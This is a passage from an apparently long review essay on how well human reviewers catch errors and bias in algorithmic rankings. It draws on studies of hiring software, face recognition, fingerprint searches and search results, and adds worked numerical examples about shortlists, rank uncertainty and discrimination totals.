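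The thresholds in this example are invented, and the real shift could be smaller if the labels are visible in the mixed pile, because the recruiter may already be more suspicious of "high fit" than of "low fit" before the cases are sorted. The shift could also be larger, because a recruiter who expects no errors may skim, which lowers her sensitivity as well as her readiness to object.

Sorting by score can also gather the hardest errors in one place. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied face recognition software, which matches two photographs as the same person when their similarity score passes a threshold. They divided false matches from four commercial algorithms into three bands by score. At the thresholds in each band, false matches are about ten times rarer than at those in the band below. They then asked 801 untrained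 people whether each pair of photographs showed the same person.

People accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% of those in the highest, and their d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.2. In the highest band, d′ also varied by algorithm, from 1.1 for one company's errors to 1.4 for another's, although the four algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues expect a similar decline when people check a list of look-alike faces, but they did not test such lists.

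The reviewers saw pairs from all three bands in random order, one at a time, without seeing the software's decisions. The experiment therefore measured how hard the errors were to spot, but not the effect of grouping similar pairs. Three quarters of the pairs also showed different people, which probably made reviewers more willing to say "different". Someone who checks only high-scoring matches at work will see few false ones, and those few will be the most convincing. I expect such a reviewer to miss more than the 21% missed in this experiment.

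### Ways to make rare errors easier to catch

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives three explanations for why people miss rare targets. People may stop looking sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or be less drawn to things that resemble one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

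Becker and colleagues list experiments in which the prevalence effect persisted even when researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of the screen they had not looked at, or split each display into two halves. Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they interrupted the search with a burst of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. People then found more of the rare targets, though they also raised more false alarms.

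Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 practice trials with feedback helped students find more of these Ts, whether the extra trials came in one block or were scattered through the task, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In later experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at letters resembling the one they had come to expect, but did not inspect more letters.

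An employer could copy this by planting the CVs of known strong candidates in the low-fit pile, as airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The planted CVs would have to resemble the software's actual errors. Planting CVs with the phrase "wages administration" might not help the recruiter spot an applicant whose two-column CV was jumbled by the software.

Changing the question has worked even better in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item on the screen most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there. The prevalence effect disappeared. The drawback is that people pick an item every time, which at an airport would mean stopping every bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

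Picking something every time is less of a problem in hiring. If the recruiter sees the 830 low-fit applicants in about 70 sets of 12, she can pick the strongest person in each. If the 20 suitable applicants are scattered at random, about 18 of the sets contain at least one, so up to 18 of her 70 picks could be suitable, or about 25%, compared with 2.4% of the whole pile. A colleague could then read only the 70 picks, where suitable applicants would be much less rare. Nobody seems to have tried this with CVs, and it works only if the recruiter can recognise the strongest of 12.

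### Applicants too close to rank

Some cases are grouped because there is no good reason to rank one above another. In the payroll example, the fourth, fifth and sixth applicants scored 79, 77 and 76, and the employer cut the list after the fifth. A rank set shows how certain such an order is by giving the probability that each applicant belongs in each place.

In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) built rank sets for a widely used hiring platform. Their program repeatedly hides randomly chosen features of an applicant's profile and rescores it with the scoring software, which gives a range of scores for each applicant. It then draws one score at random from each applicant's range and ranks the applicants by those scores. After many draws, the probability that an applicant ranks fifth, for example, is the share of draws in which they came fifth.

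Suppose that rescoring could give each of the three payroll applicants any of three equally likely scores. There are 27 possible combinations, so we can count exactly how often each applicant takes each place.

| | Possible scores | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with 79 | 84, 79, 74 | 52% | 30% | 19% | 4.7 |
| Applicant with 77 | 80, 77, 71 | 22% | 33% | 44% | 5.2 |
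| Applicant with 76 | 82, 76, 73 | 26% | 37% | 37% | 5.1 |

The applicant who scored 76 missed the cut by one point but has a slightly better average place than the one who made it. A recruiter who saw these figures would have good reason to read both CVs.

Nair and colleagues also calculate each applicant's entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread across the possible places. Entropy is zero for someone who always ranks in the same place and highest for someone equally likely to rank in any place. Their prototype lists applicants by average place and shows those with high entropy in a separate table, so that recruiters can look at them more closely.

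They tested the method on real job adverts, with 1,000 candidates and a 50-person shortlist for each job. Most candidates' rank sets overlapped so much that the software could not tell the candidates apart. For a payroll implementation specialist, the published similarity figure implies that only 20 of the 50 people on the ordinary shortlist were also on the one based on average place. The two shortlists shared more than half their candidates for only one of the 16 jobs in the paper's table.

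The difference between the two shortlists doesn't show which is better. Hiding someone's payroll experience should lower her score for a payroll job, so the method partly measures how much a score depends on a few facts, rather than how likely it is to be wrong. In a simulation, Nair and colleagues found that averaging ranks brought the order closer to the truth, but they had added random noise to known true scores. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of real applicants.

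The designers also showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, human resources professionals and policymakers in a half-day focus group. The participants liked the main idea but said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and would probably need training. One pointed out that a separate table of uncertain candidates might make the uncertainty look like the candidates' fault rather than the software's. This feedback was useful for the design, but the participants did not check rankings with and without rank sets, so the focus group gives no evidence that rank sets help people catch errors.

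Banding is an older and simpler method, which treats scores as tied if they are too close to tell apart. Salem and colleagues argue that it offers American employers a legal way to allow for uncertain or biased scores. One common formula for the width of a band is:

width = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the correlation between two scorings of the same people. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the reliability is 0.9, the band is 8.8 points wide. Starting from the top score of 91, the first band holds the applicants with 91, 88 and 84. The next band starts at 79 and includes 77 and 76, so a cut after the fifth applicant would separate the applicants with 77 and 76, even though the method treats them as equal.

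Fixed bands also create false boundaries. The applicants who scored 84 and 79 fall in different bands, although they are only five points apart. Salem and colleagues use a partial order, which ranks one person above another only when the evidence supports it and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. If the required gap is 8.8 points, the applicants who scored 91 and 88 rank above those who scored 79, 77 and 76, while the applicant who scored 84 is unranked relative to all the others.

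Both methods prevent some ordering errors by leaving the applicants in a group unranked, so the recruiter has to compare them. They also discard information. On the assumptions above, the applicant with 91 has a better than 90% chance of deserving a higher score than the one with 84, yet both are in the same band and count as equals. Consistent mistakes can still make a wrong score look certain. If the software jumbles an applicant's two-column CV every time, neither rescoring nor a reliability figure will show that her application needs another look.

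A false order may do less damage when reviewers read the whole application. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions that randomised which of two models' scores reviewers saw. Which score they saw did not systematically sway their decisions. According to the paper, this does not prove that the reviewers were providing real oversight. They might have corrected for an unreliable score or paid little attention to it.

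## How do the order, scores and length of a list affect checking?

A ranked list lets a reviewer compare several options, but it also shows her the algorithm's answer before she has worked out her own. She will probably read the top entry first and expect it to be the best. This is a position effect, in which an option's place in the list influences her judgement independently of its quality. If the effect is strong, she may approve an order she would have rejected if she had first seen the options unranked.

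Experiments with search results and fingerprints show that an item's position in a list changes where people look and for how long. The evidence that it changes their final decisions is more mixed. People also make many errors when a list is long or full of close look-alikes, even if the order is uninformative.

### Passing on the top few

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analyse an algorithm that ranks n options and passes its top k to a person, who picks one. The goal is to pick the best option, and the person can't see anything below the cut. If k is 1, the algorithm is in effect deciding alone. If k equals n, the person is. In between, both have to get something right:

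chance of success = chance that the best option survives the cut × chance that the person then picks it

Suppose a recruiter would find the best applicant 70% of the time if she read every CV herself. Her software produces a shortlist that includes the best applicant 85% of the time, and when it does, she picks that applicant 80% of the time. She therefore finds the best applicant 68% of the time with the software (0.85 × 0.80), slightly less often than without it, even though she chooses better from a shortlist than from the full pile. If she picked correctly from those shortlists 90% of the time, she would find the best applicant 76.5% of the time. Leaving aside the hours it saves, the software is worth using only if she picks correctly from them more than about 82% of the time. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the best applicant, but she is usually less likely to pick that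 applicant from it because there are more people she could mistake for the best.

Combining a recruiter's judgment with a software ranking helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the correct order of three applicants is Anna, Bea, Carl. The software ranks them Carl, Anna, Bea, and the recruiter would rank them Bea, Anna, Carl, so either alone would choose the wrong person. But if the software shows her only its top two, Carl and Anna, she picks Anna, because Bea is no longer an option and she ranks Anna above Carl. The recruiter can also make the result worse if the software correctly puts Anna first, with Carl second, but she prefers Carl.

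Donahue and colleagues prove that cases in which the person rescues the algorithm and cases in which she spoils its correct choice come in matching pairs. The person therefore improves on the algorithm only if the rescues are more likely. To find out when they are, the researchers use the Mallows model, a standard formula in which an ordering is less likely the more pairs it gets wrong:

probability of an ordering ∝ e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

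A higher φ means a more accurate ranker. Donahue and colleagues show that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, having the algorithm pass exactly two options to the person always beats either working alone.

This changes if the person anchors on the algorithm's order, letting it influence her own. In the model, the algorithm's order has a weight between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she treats it as the truth and adds her own mistakes). At a weight of 1, the two together always do worse than the algorithm alone, however many options the algorithm passes on and however accurate she or the algorithm is. She is then as likely to override the algorithm's first choice when it is right as when it is wrong. Since the first choice is more often the best option than any lower one, her overrides do more harm than good.

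The formula is easy to work out for three options when the algorithm passes two of them to the person. With φ set to 1 for both the person and the algorithm, either one alone would pick the best option 67% of the time.

| Weight on the algorithm's order | How often the pair picks the best option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 55% |

Independent judgement adds less than three percentage points here, and a weight of a quarter is enough to eliminate that gain. In simulations with five options, Donahue and colleagues found that partly anchored pairs could still outperform either partner alone when the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

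The recruiter's accuracy matters more than the software's because she makes the final choice. Suppose that, working alone, one of them would pick the best of three applicants 74.2% of the time and the other 66.5%. If the recruiter is the better one and does not anchor, the pair succeeds 74.3% of the time, barely more often than she would alone. If the software is the better one, the pair succeeds 71% of the time, so the employer would do better to let the software choose. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Donahue (2023) notes that algorithms already outperform people in many places that use them, so gains from pairing the two may be rare.

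In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) prove that people can gain more from an algorithm that ranks options differently from them than from one that shares their ranking, as long as its different mistakes are not too serious. In their example, Alice is choosing between three driving routes. She would like the first best, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the better one. If an app with her preferences shortlisted the best two, she would still choose wrongly 10% of the time. An app that showed her the first and third would always lead her to the right route, because she never confuses those two.

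A recruiter might choose well from such a shortlist, but she could not check it properly, because it omits the runner-up by design. Both papers also rely on proofs and simulations, but measuring how much people anchor on a displayed order requires experiments.

### Search results in reverse

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment that reordered Google's results for some students and tracked all the students' eye movements. Each student did ten search tasks. One group saw the results in Google's order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw all ten results in reverse. If Google's order was right, all 45 pairs of results in the reversed list were in the wrong order.

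The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. They looked more carefully at the reversed results but were still less successful at the tasks. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong without fully correcting for it. The researchers changed only the order, and the planted errors resembled an algorithm's, so this is fairly direct evidence of a position effect. However, the students were trying to find a page and had not been asked to check the ranking.

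A later replication, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, had more encouraging results. It tested 25 students in Germany in April 2016. Students who saw the results in reverse order spent an average of 38 seconds on the results page, compared with 17 seconds for those who saw the normal order. Position influenced what they looked at more than relevance did, but relevance determined what they clicked. Only about eight students saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of position on clicks. The researchers also wrote new search tasks, which may have made the right result easier to recognise.

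Readers who want a good enough answer have little reason to go far down a list. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, model a screener who reads job applications in order and stops after finding enough people who meet the requirements. Even if she judges everyone perfectly, she may never see the best applicant. If she also tires, two equally good applicants may get different scores because one comes later. These results come from simulations, but Alvarez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pei and colleagues on a college's grading software. The software listed homework alphabetically, and students with equally good work got different grades depending on their surnames. Alphabetical order doesn't indicate quality, so graders had no good reason to be influenced by it.

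### Fingerprints moved up and down a list

Professionals who have to examine every option should be less vulnerable. Dror and Wertheim tested this in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011; shorter journal version, 2012) with 23 fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. The examiners were given marks like those found at crime scenes, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints from a database search, and had to give a verdict on every candidate.

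For each of the 160 marks, the researchers put the true match first, near the top, near the bottom or last in the list, or left it out. They gave different versions to different examiners so they could compare how examiners judged the same pair of prints at different positions.

Examiners failed to identify the true match 27% of the time. The failure rate was 26% when the match was first, 28% when it was near the top, 31% when it was near the bottom and 26% when it was last, but these differences were well within chance. Examiners spent longer on the true match when it came first. Quick comparisons produced more errors than slow ones, and position mattered more in the quick ones (p = 0.007).

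Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners spent less time on prints lower in the list and therefore missed more of them. This may be right, but the researchers controlled only the position of the print, not how long examiners looked at it. An examiner may have been quick because she was tired, or because the print looked clearly different. The overall failure rates are a fairer test, and they show no clear effect of position.

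The pattern was stronger for false matches, which examiners declared in 49 of 55,200 comparisons, mostly with candidates at or near the top of the list. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list, which suggests a slip of the mouse, but the other 12 also clustered near the top. Some false matches came from lists in which the true match was lower down. Dror and Wertheim take this as a sign that position misled the examiners. But search software puts the prints that most resemble the mark at the top, so false matches could cluster there even if examiners ignored the order.

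Two further experiments changed the scores shown beside the prints. In some lists, the researchers also shuffled the prints, so neither place nor score reflected how closely a print resembled the mark. In one experiment, examiners missed more true matches in the shuffled lists (p = 0.004). In the other, neither shuffling nor the position of the match made a detectable difference. Widening the score range had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment, though in the second, examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores.

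The order and scores affected fingerprint examiners' attention more clearly than their accuracy. Having to judge every candidate print may have protected their accuracy, but recruiters lack that protection if they can stop at the third CV.

### Lists of look-alikes

Removing the order does not make a list easy to check. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test from Australian passport photographs. For each applicant's photograph, commercial software searched a database of more than a million people and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces and asked people whether any of them was the applicant and, if so, which one.

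| | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The officers had worked in the passport office for an average of eight years, but those with longer service did no better than newcomers. Accuracy among individual staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

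White and colleagues measured how many errors remain when a list has no meaningful order, but they did not compare display formats. In an earlier study they cite, people made errors on about 30% of ten-face line-ups, but researchers had picked those faces from a much smaller set. Software that searches a million faces finds much closer lookalikes. White and colleagues also point to the years between the two passport photographs. This gap made the applicant harder to recognise when he was in the list, but it can't explain why people so often picked somebody when he wasn't.

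The faces on a list are therefore similar and hard to tell apart, because the software selected them for their resemblance to the same face. CVs on a shortlist are also hard to tell apart if applicants have copied the phrases that the software scores highly.

The specialist examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say he wasn't. Training or selection may have made this group better at rejecting wrong faces but not at recognising the right one. There were only seven examiners, so this evidence is weak.

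Longer lists make checking harder. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the number of candidate faces shown to inexperienced people and experienced reviewers. With lists of 100 faces, both groups found fewer true matches, raised more false alarms, took longer and felt less confident. Their correct answers tended to come quickly, and people seemed to start guessing if a search failed.

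An agency might still want a long list to avoid leaving out the right person. According to White and colleagues, the software in their test put the right face among its top eight about 90% of the time in a benchmark using police photographs. Extending the list to 100 could add the right face in at most the other 10% of searches. If reviewers find the right face in the longer list even a tenth less often than in the shorter one (say, 54% of the time instead of 60%), the agency makes no more correct identifications and has more false alarms to deal with.

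Many systems also print a score beside each face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to compare an image of a robber with three candidates, who had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate with the top score as more similar to the robber (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and lowest (3.2) scores. But they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the culprit (35%, 32% and 34% of those who picked someone).

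None of the three candidates was the robber, but 74% of participants picked one of them. The score changed how similar participants thought the faces looked, but not whom they accused. In a second task, the researchers randomly attached facts about the candidates' lives instead of scores. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes, about twice the share who chose each of the others. This doesn't prove that facts have more influence than numbers, because the two tasks also used different faces. Most participants also failed a check of whether they remembered the details, which might have hidden a modest effect of the scores.

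Choosing better reviewers may help more than changing the display. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi, who tested the face-recognition ability of nearly 4,000 people and compared their judgements with those of six recognition systems. The people who scored highest agreed most with the software. The article doesn't report how often they caught a system's errors, so it is unclear whether they agreed because both were right or because they shared the software's mistakes.

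### When the right answer is missing

A reviewer can pick the best option from a list only if the list includes it. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, by Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), reports one of the few experiments that deliberately left correct options out. Eighteen medical students and recent graduates labelled terms in doctors' notes, choosing from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 medical concepts. When a user highlighted a term such as "echo", the system could suggest ten labels, and the user could accept one or search the whole vocabulary for a better one.

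Five people worked without suggestions, and six saw the system's normal suggestions. For the other seven, the researchers removed the correct label from a quarter of the less obvious cases. These users could have found every missing label by searching.

| Group and type of term | Searched further |
|---|---|
| Normal suggestions, correct label present | 17% |
| Normal suggestions, system had no correct label | 85% |
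| Weakened suggestions, system had no correct label | 82% |
| Weakened suggestions, researchers had removed the correct label | 73% |

Users were good at recognising cases the system couldn't handle, and in those cases they nearly always searched. They searched less when the system could normally handle the case but the correct label was missing from its list. They got 53% of those terms right, fewer than people who saw no suggestions (76%) or the full suggestions (also 76%). Some users chose a near miss, such as "ultrasonography" instead of "echocardiogram", and others recorded that no suitable label existed.

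Accuracy fell much more than searching did, so users must also have searched badly or given up early. The exact figures are uncertain because the weakened group had only seven people. However, suggestions halved the typical time per label, from six seconds to three, and did not reduce accuracy overall.

In a second stage, Levy and colleagues gave some users notes in which the system had already marked many of the terms. These users were less likely to add terms the system had missed, though they said afterwards that they had been thorough. They corrected wrong labels on marked terms more readily than they added missing ones.

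A recruiter would find omissions harder to detect than these users did. A reader who sees the word "echo" in a doctor's note knows what kind of label to expect, so she can notice that it is missing. A recruiter looking at a shortlist of five payroll managers has no such clue that a better one is in 140th place. The users in the experiment could also search everything, which not all hiring software allows.

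### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the list. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this for face searches, and some fingerprint examiners have called for it, but there is little evidence that it helps. Shuffling increased the number of missed matches in one of the two fingerprint experiments and made no detectable difference in the other. But those examiners didn't know the lists were shuffled, and the scores beside the prints were misleading. Examiners who know the order is random may spread their attention more evenly.

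Shuffling also throws away useful information. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of true matches in the first half of a list and 60% in the second half, where she is less careful. Suppose also that the software puts the true match in the first half 90% of the time.

| Per 100 lists with a true match | Found in the software's order | Found after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranked the match in the first half (90) | 72 | 63 |
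| Software ranked the match in the second half (10) | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 78 | 70 |

When the list is shuffled, the person checking it catches slightly more of the software's ranking errors but misses many more of the matches that the software ranked well. Shuffling would be worthwhile only if it made her read the whole list more carefully, or if the software's order was little better than chance. Dror and Wertheim themselves say that the case for a random order is far from clear.

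A better-supported idea is to keep the options on one page but make their order less obvious. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, asked students to research two competing treatments for a disease of the spine. When an ordinary list put the least trustworthy sources first, students opened fewer of the trustworthy ones and used less of their information. When a second study showed the same results in a grid, students mostly chose the trustworthy sources, whether they were in the top or bottom row.

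Kammerer and Gerjets suggest that people can't tell whether a grid is ranked across, down or not at all. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Resnick and colleagues showed search results in a table with a column for each kind of information. At least half of the people using the table compared several results before choosing, while most people using a list took the first one that seemed suitable. However, the list and the grid were in separate studies, and the participants were students looking for information, not reviewers looking for an algorithm's errors.

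Hiding the scores looks less promising. Randomly assigned scores changed people's impressions of faces but not their choices, and stretching the scores did not significantly change how many fingerprint matches examiners missed. Without scores, a recruiter also can't report that 84 is too high for an unqualified applicant or see which applicants are nearly tied. An employer could instead hide the scores until the recruiter has made her own assessment.

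Asking reviewers to rank the options before they see the algorithm's order has the best support in theory, because it keeps their judgement independent. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) offers some practical support. It reports that combining one facial examiner's answers with the leading algorithm's produced a perfect score on a face-matching test, which neither achieved alone. But the researchers combined the answers, and the results are less impressive when people have to reconcile the two themselves. In the heart-sound trial described earlier, physicians who formed their own view first did no better than those who saw the AI's answer straight away.

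A recruiter with five CVs could easily compare her own ranking with the software's. She would first read the CVs in random order, without scores, and write down her ranking. The software would then show her only the pairs, out of ten possible, that the two rankings order differently. This resembles the method that helped people correct their apartment prices, and it would show which changes she made after seeing the software's order. Nobody seems to have tested it on an algorithmic ranking of job applicants.

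None of these remedies helps an applicant who never reached the list, such as the woman whom the software ranked 140th because her CV had two columns. Reading the next ten CVs would not reach her, and reading ten of the 195 rejected CVs at random would find her only about 5% of the time. The employer would do better to check CVs that the software may have misread, such as those from which it extracted unusually little text.

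## Can reviewers see a bias that runs through a whole ranking?

A reviewer can rarely see a bias against a group by comparing a handful of candidates. A fair algorithm will sometimes favour men several times in a row, and a biased one may put a man first for reasons that look sound each time. The reviewer needs totals from many decisions to tell them apart. The most direct evidence for this comes from experiments on pay in imaginary companies, and nobody seems to have repeated them with an algorithm's rankings. In newer hiring experiments, people saw two or five candidates at once, and biased AI recommendations changed whom they chose, even when the researchers had told them about the bias.

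### Six defensible decisions

Suppose six branches of a company each need a payroll manager, and each has two finalists, a woman and a man. Software ranks the finalists using their years of experience and an interview score out of 10.

| Branch | Woman | Man | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years, interview 6 | 6 years, interview 8 | Man |
| 2 | 5 years, interview 8 | 8 years, interview 6 | Man |
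| 3 | 7 years, interview 7 | 5 years, interview 9 | Man |
| 4 | 4 years, interview 9 | 7 years, interview 7 | Man |
| 5 | 8 years, interview 6 | 5 years, interview 8 | Man |
| 6 | 6 years, interview 8 | 8 years, interview 6 | Man |

Each decision is defensible on its own, because the man always has either more experience or a better interview score. But the software ranked the man first all six times, although the women and the men have the same average experience (6.5 years) and the same average interview score (7.3). If it were equally likely to rank either finalist first, the man would come first all six times with a probability of only 1 in 64.

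Branches 2 and 5 show the bias most clearly. In each, one finalist has eight years of experience and a score of 6, and the other has five years and an 8. The man wins both times, even though he has more experience in branch 2 and less in branch 5. A recruiter who handles only one branch can't see this pattern, even with both finalists side by side.

Research on this problem grew out of a puzzling finding about working women. Brake's *Perceiving Subtle Sexism* describes a 1978 study of 400 workers in which women reported no more grievances about their own jobs than men did, despite objective evidence of sex discrimination against them. Later studies found that women often recognise discrimination against women in general but deny experiencing it themselves. They can't all be right, because the members of a group can't all suffer less discrimination than the group's average.

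Crosby and colleagues (1986), in *Cognitive Biases in the Perception of Discrimination*, suspected that a lack of information was part of the explanation. A woman who knows only her own salary and that of one male colleague can usually think of an innocent reason for the difference. The researchers gave students figures on the qualifications and pay of women and men in a hypothetical company that underpaid women. Students who saw the figures all together perceived more discrimination than those who saw the same figures in instalments.

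*Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (Rutte et al., 1994) examines which kinds of unfairness people notice. Participants read about the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company that underpaid one gender relative to its qualifications. They rated how fair the salaries were and then tried to recall each gender's average qualifications. Participants easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified gender earned less within a department, which the researchers call ordinal inequity. Discrimination was harder to detect when the better-qualified gender earned more within each department, even though one gender was still underpaid for its qualifications.

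Suppose the women in one department average 8 out of 10 for qualifications and earn £42,000, while the men average 7 and earn £46,000. Anyone can see the problem from those four numbers. In another department, the women average 7 and earn £40,000, while the men average 8 and earn £52,000. The men should earn more here because they are better qualified, but to judge whether one extra point justifies £12,000, a reader has to work out what a point is worth elsewhere in the company. In ranking terms, the first department has a misordering error and the second has a level error that affects a whole group.

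Participants also judged the discrimination more unfair when it disadvantaged women than when it disadvantaged men. A reviewer's expectations about who suffers discrimination may therefore influence what she reports, whatever the format.

### Checking cases against a known rule

Reviewers can find biased decisions one at a time if they know exactly what the right decision would have been. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule that determined, from three performance scores, whether an employee deserved a pay rise. Participants then read about complaints of biased decisions by a panel of supervisors. For each employee, they saw a portrait, a name, the three scores and the panel's decision, and they flagged decisions that might be biased. A decision counted as a signal if it broke the rule, either by denying a deserved rise or by granting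 an undeserved one.

This design allowed Jakob and colleagues to separate people's sensitivity from their threshold for objecting. Most earlier researchers could not do this because they showed each participant only a few cases. Across five studies, people perceived more discrimination when a decision harmed the employee and when it fitted their idea of typical discrimination, such as a company denying a woman a rise. This fit changed their threshold for objecting. Harm also had a large effect on the threshold, but only a small effect on sensitivity.

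So an employer can't measure an algorithm's bias by counting a reviewer's flags. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 50 women and 50 men, and the reviewer flags 35 of the women and 20 of the men because she is more ready to suspect bias against women. An employer who counted her flags would conclude that the software is biased against women, even though it wrongly rejected as many men. The employer should count the software's decisions instead.

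The decisions in the experiment came from a human panel. Everyone saw them one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether another format would have helped. Recruiters also rarely have a rule like the one the participants learned. Without such a rule, a recruiter may know that a woman came second but not whether she should have come first.

### How totals can mislead

Totals can create a false impression of bias, depending on which ones a reviewer sees. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination*, found that people judge the same hiring decisions differently when shown who was accepted than when shown who was rejected. The effect appeared in American, Asian and European samples, for discrimination by gender, race and political orientation, and whether or not the decision-maker was discriminating. Hsee and Li explain the effect by proposing that people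 expect roughly equal numbers in whichever group they see, and don't work out the numbers in the other.

Suppose 160 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 40 of the men and 10 of the women. A recruiter who reads "40 men and 10 women shortlisted" may suspect a bias against women. If she instead reads "120 men and 30 women rejected", she may suspect no bias, or a bias against men. Both descriptions refer to the same decisions, and the software shortlisted 25% of each gender. A display that gives these percentages would spare the reviewer the calculation.

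Adding up different jobs can mislead even a reviewer who looks at percentages. Suppose the company is hiring both payroll managers and payroll clerks.

| Job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll manager | 32 of 160 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Payroll clerk | 24 of 40 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Both jobs | 56 of 200 (28%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

Women's overall rate is much lower because most of them applied for the job with more competition. The software treated women and men alike for each job, at least by this measure. With other numbers, the overall figures can hide a bias within every job. A gap in the rates for a single job doesn't prove bias either, unless the women and men who applied were about equally qualified. Reviewers therefore need the totals broken down by job, and ideally by the main qualifications too.

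### Two displays of the same bias report

Software can compute these figures, but someone has to decide which ones to show. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of showing them. In the study, 16 people who train machine learning models at a large technology company imagined auditing models that rated employees as below, meeting or above requirements. The participants reviewed figures for combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as Hispanic men, and bookmarked any that deserved further investigation.

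For each group, the tool calculated ten measures, such as the share of employees it had rated correctly and the share it had rated above requirements. It compared each with the same measure for everyone outside the group and flagged statistically significant differences. One display showed every measure, with the flagged ones highlighted in yellow. The other listed only the flagged measures, and participants could click on a group's name to see the rest. Participants used both displays for up to ten minutes each, in varying order and with a different dataset for each.

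| Average per participant | All measures, flagged ones highlighted | List of flagged measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures bookmarked (of 12) | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Unflagged measures bookmarked | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Share of bookmarks that the tool had flagged | 78% | 94% |
| Time taken | 7.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

With the list, participants bookmarked far fewer of the measures that the tool had not flagged (p = 0.014), although the researchers had reminded them that they could look at those too. The differences in how many flagged measures they bookmarked and how long they took could easily be due to chance. As with a shortlist of applicants, people mostly chose from what the software showed them.

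Participants had sensible reasons for bookmarking unflagged measures. Some picked extreme values, such as a group in which the model rated nobody above requirements. One worried about low accuracy for a group with few examples in the training data. Statistical tests often miss real differences in small groups, so there is good reason to look beyond the flagged measures. But they also produce false alarms. If a tool checks 100 measures of a perfectly fair model and flags everything with p below 0.05, it will flag about five by chance.

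This is one of the few experiments to vary how an algorithm's possible biases are displayed, but it doesn't show which display helps people find more real biases. Law and colleagues had no list of real biases to check against, so an extra bookmark could mark a real bias or a false alarm. Both displays showed group totals rather than individual employees. Participants were split on which display they preferred. Some found the full one overwhelming, and others liked being able to compare all the groups.

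### Biased recommendations for five candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people choose job candidates when a biased AI recommends some of them. They recruited Americans online, 528 of whom provided usable data. Each participant filled four vacancies for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview.

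Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All five were men. Other people had rated the work histories beforehand, and the researchers used the four with the most similar ratings. Names and membership of student and community organisations signalled each candidate's race. The fifth candidate was of another race and had experience in a different occupation, and the AI never recommended him.

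Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often White candidates were in the majority.

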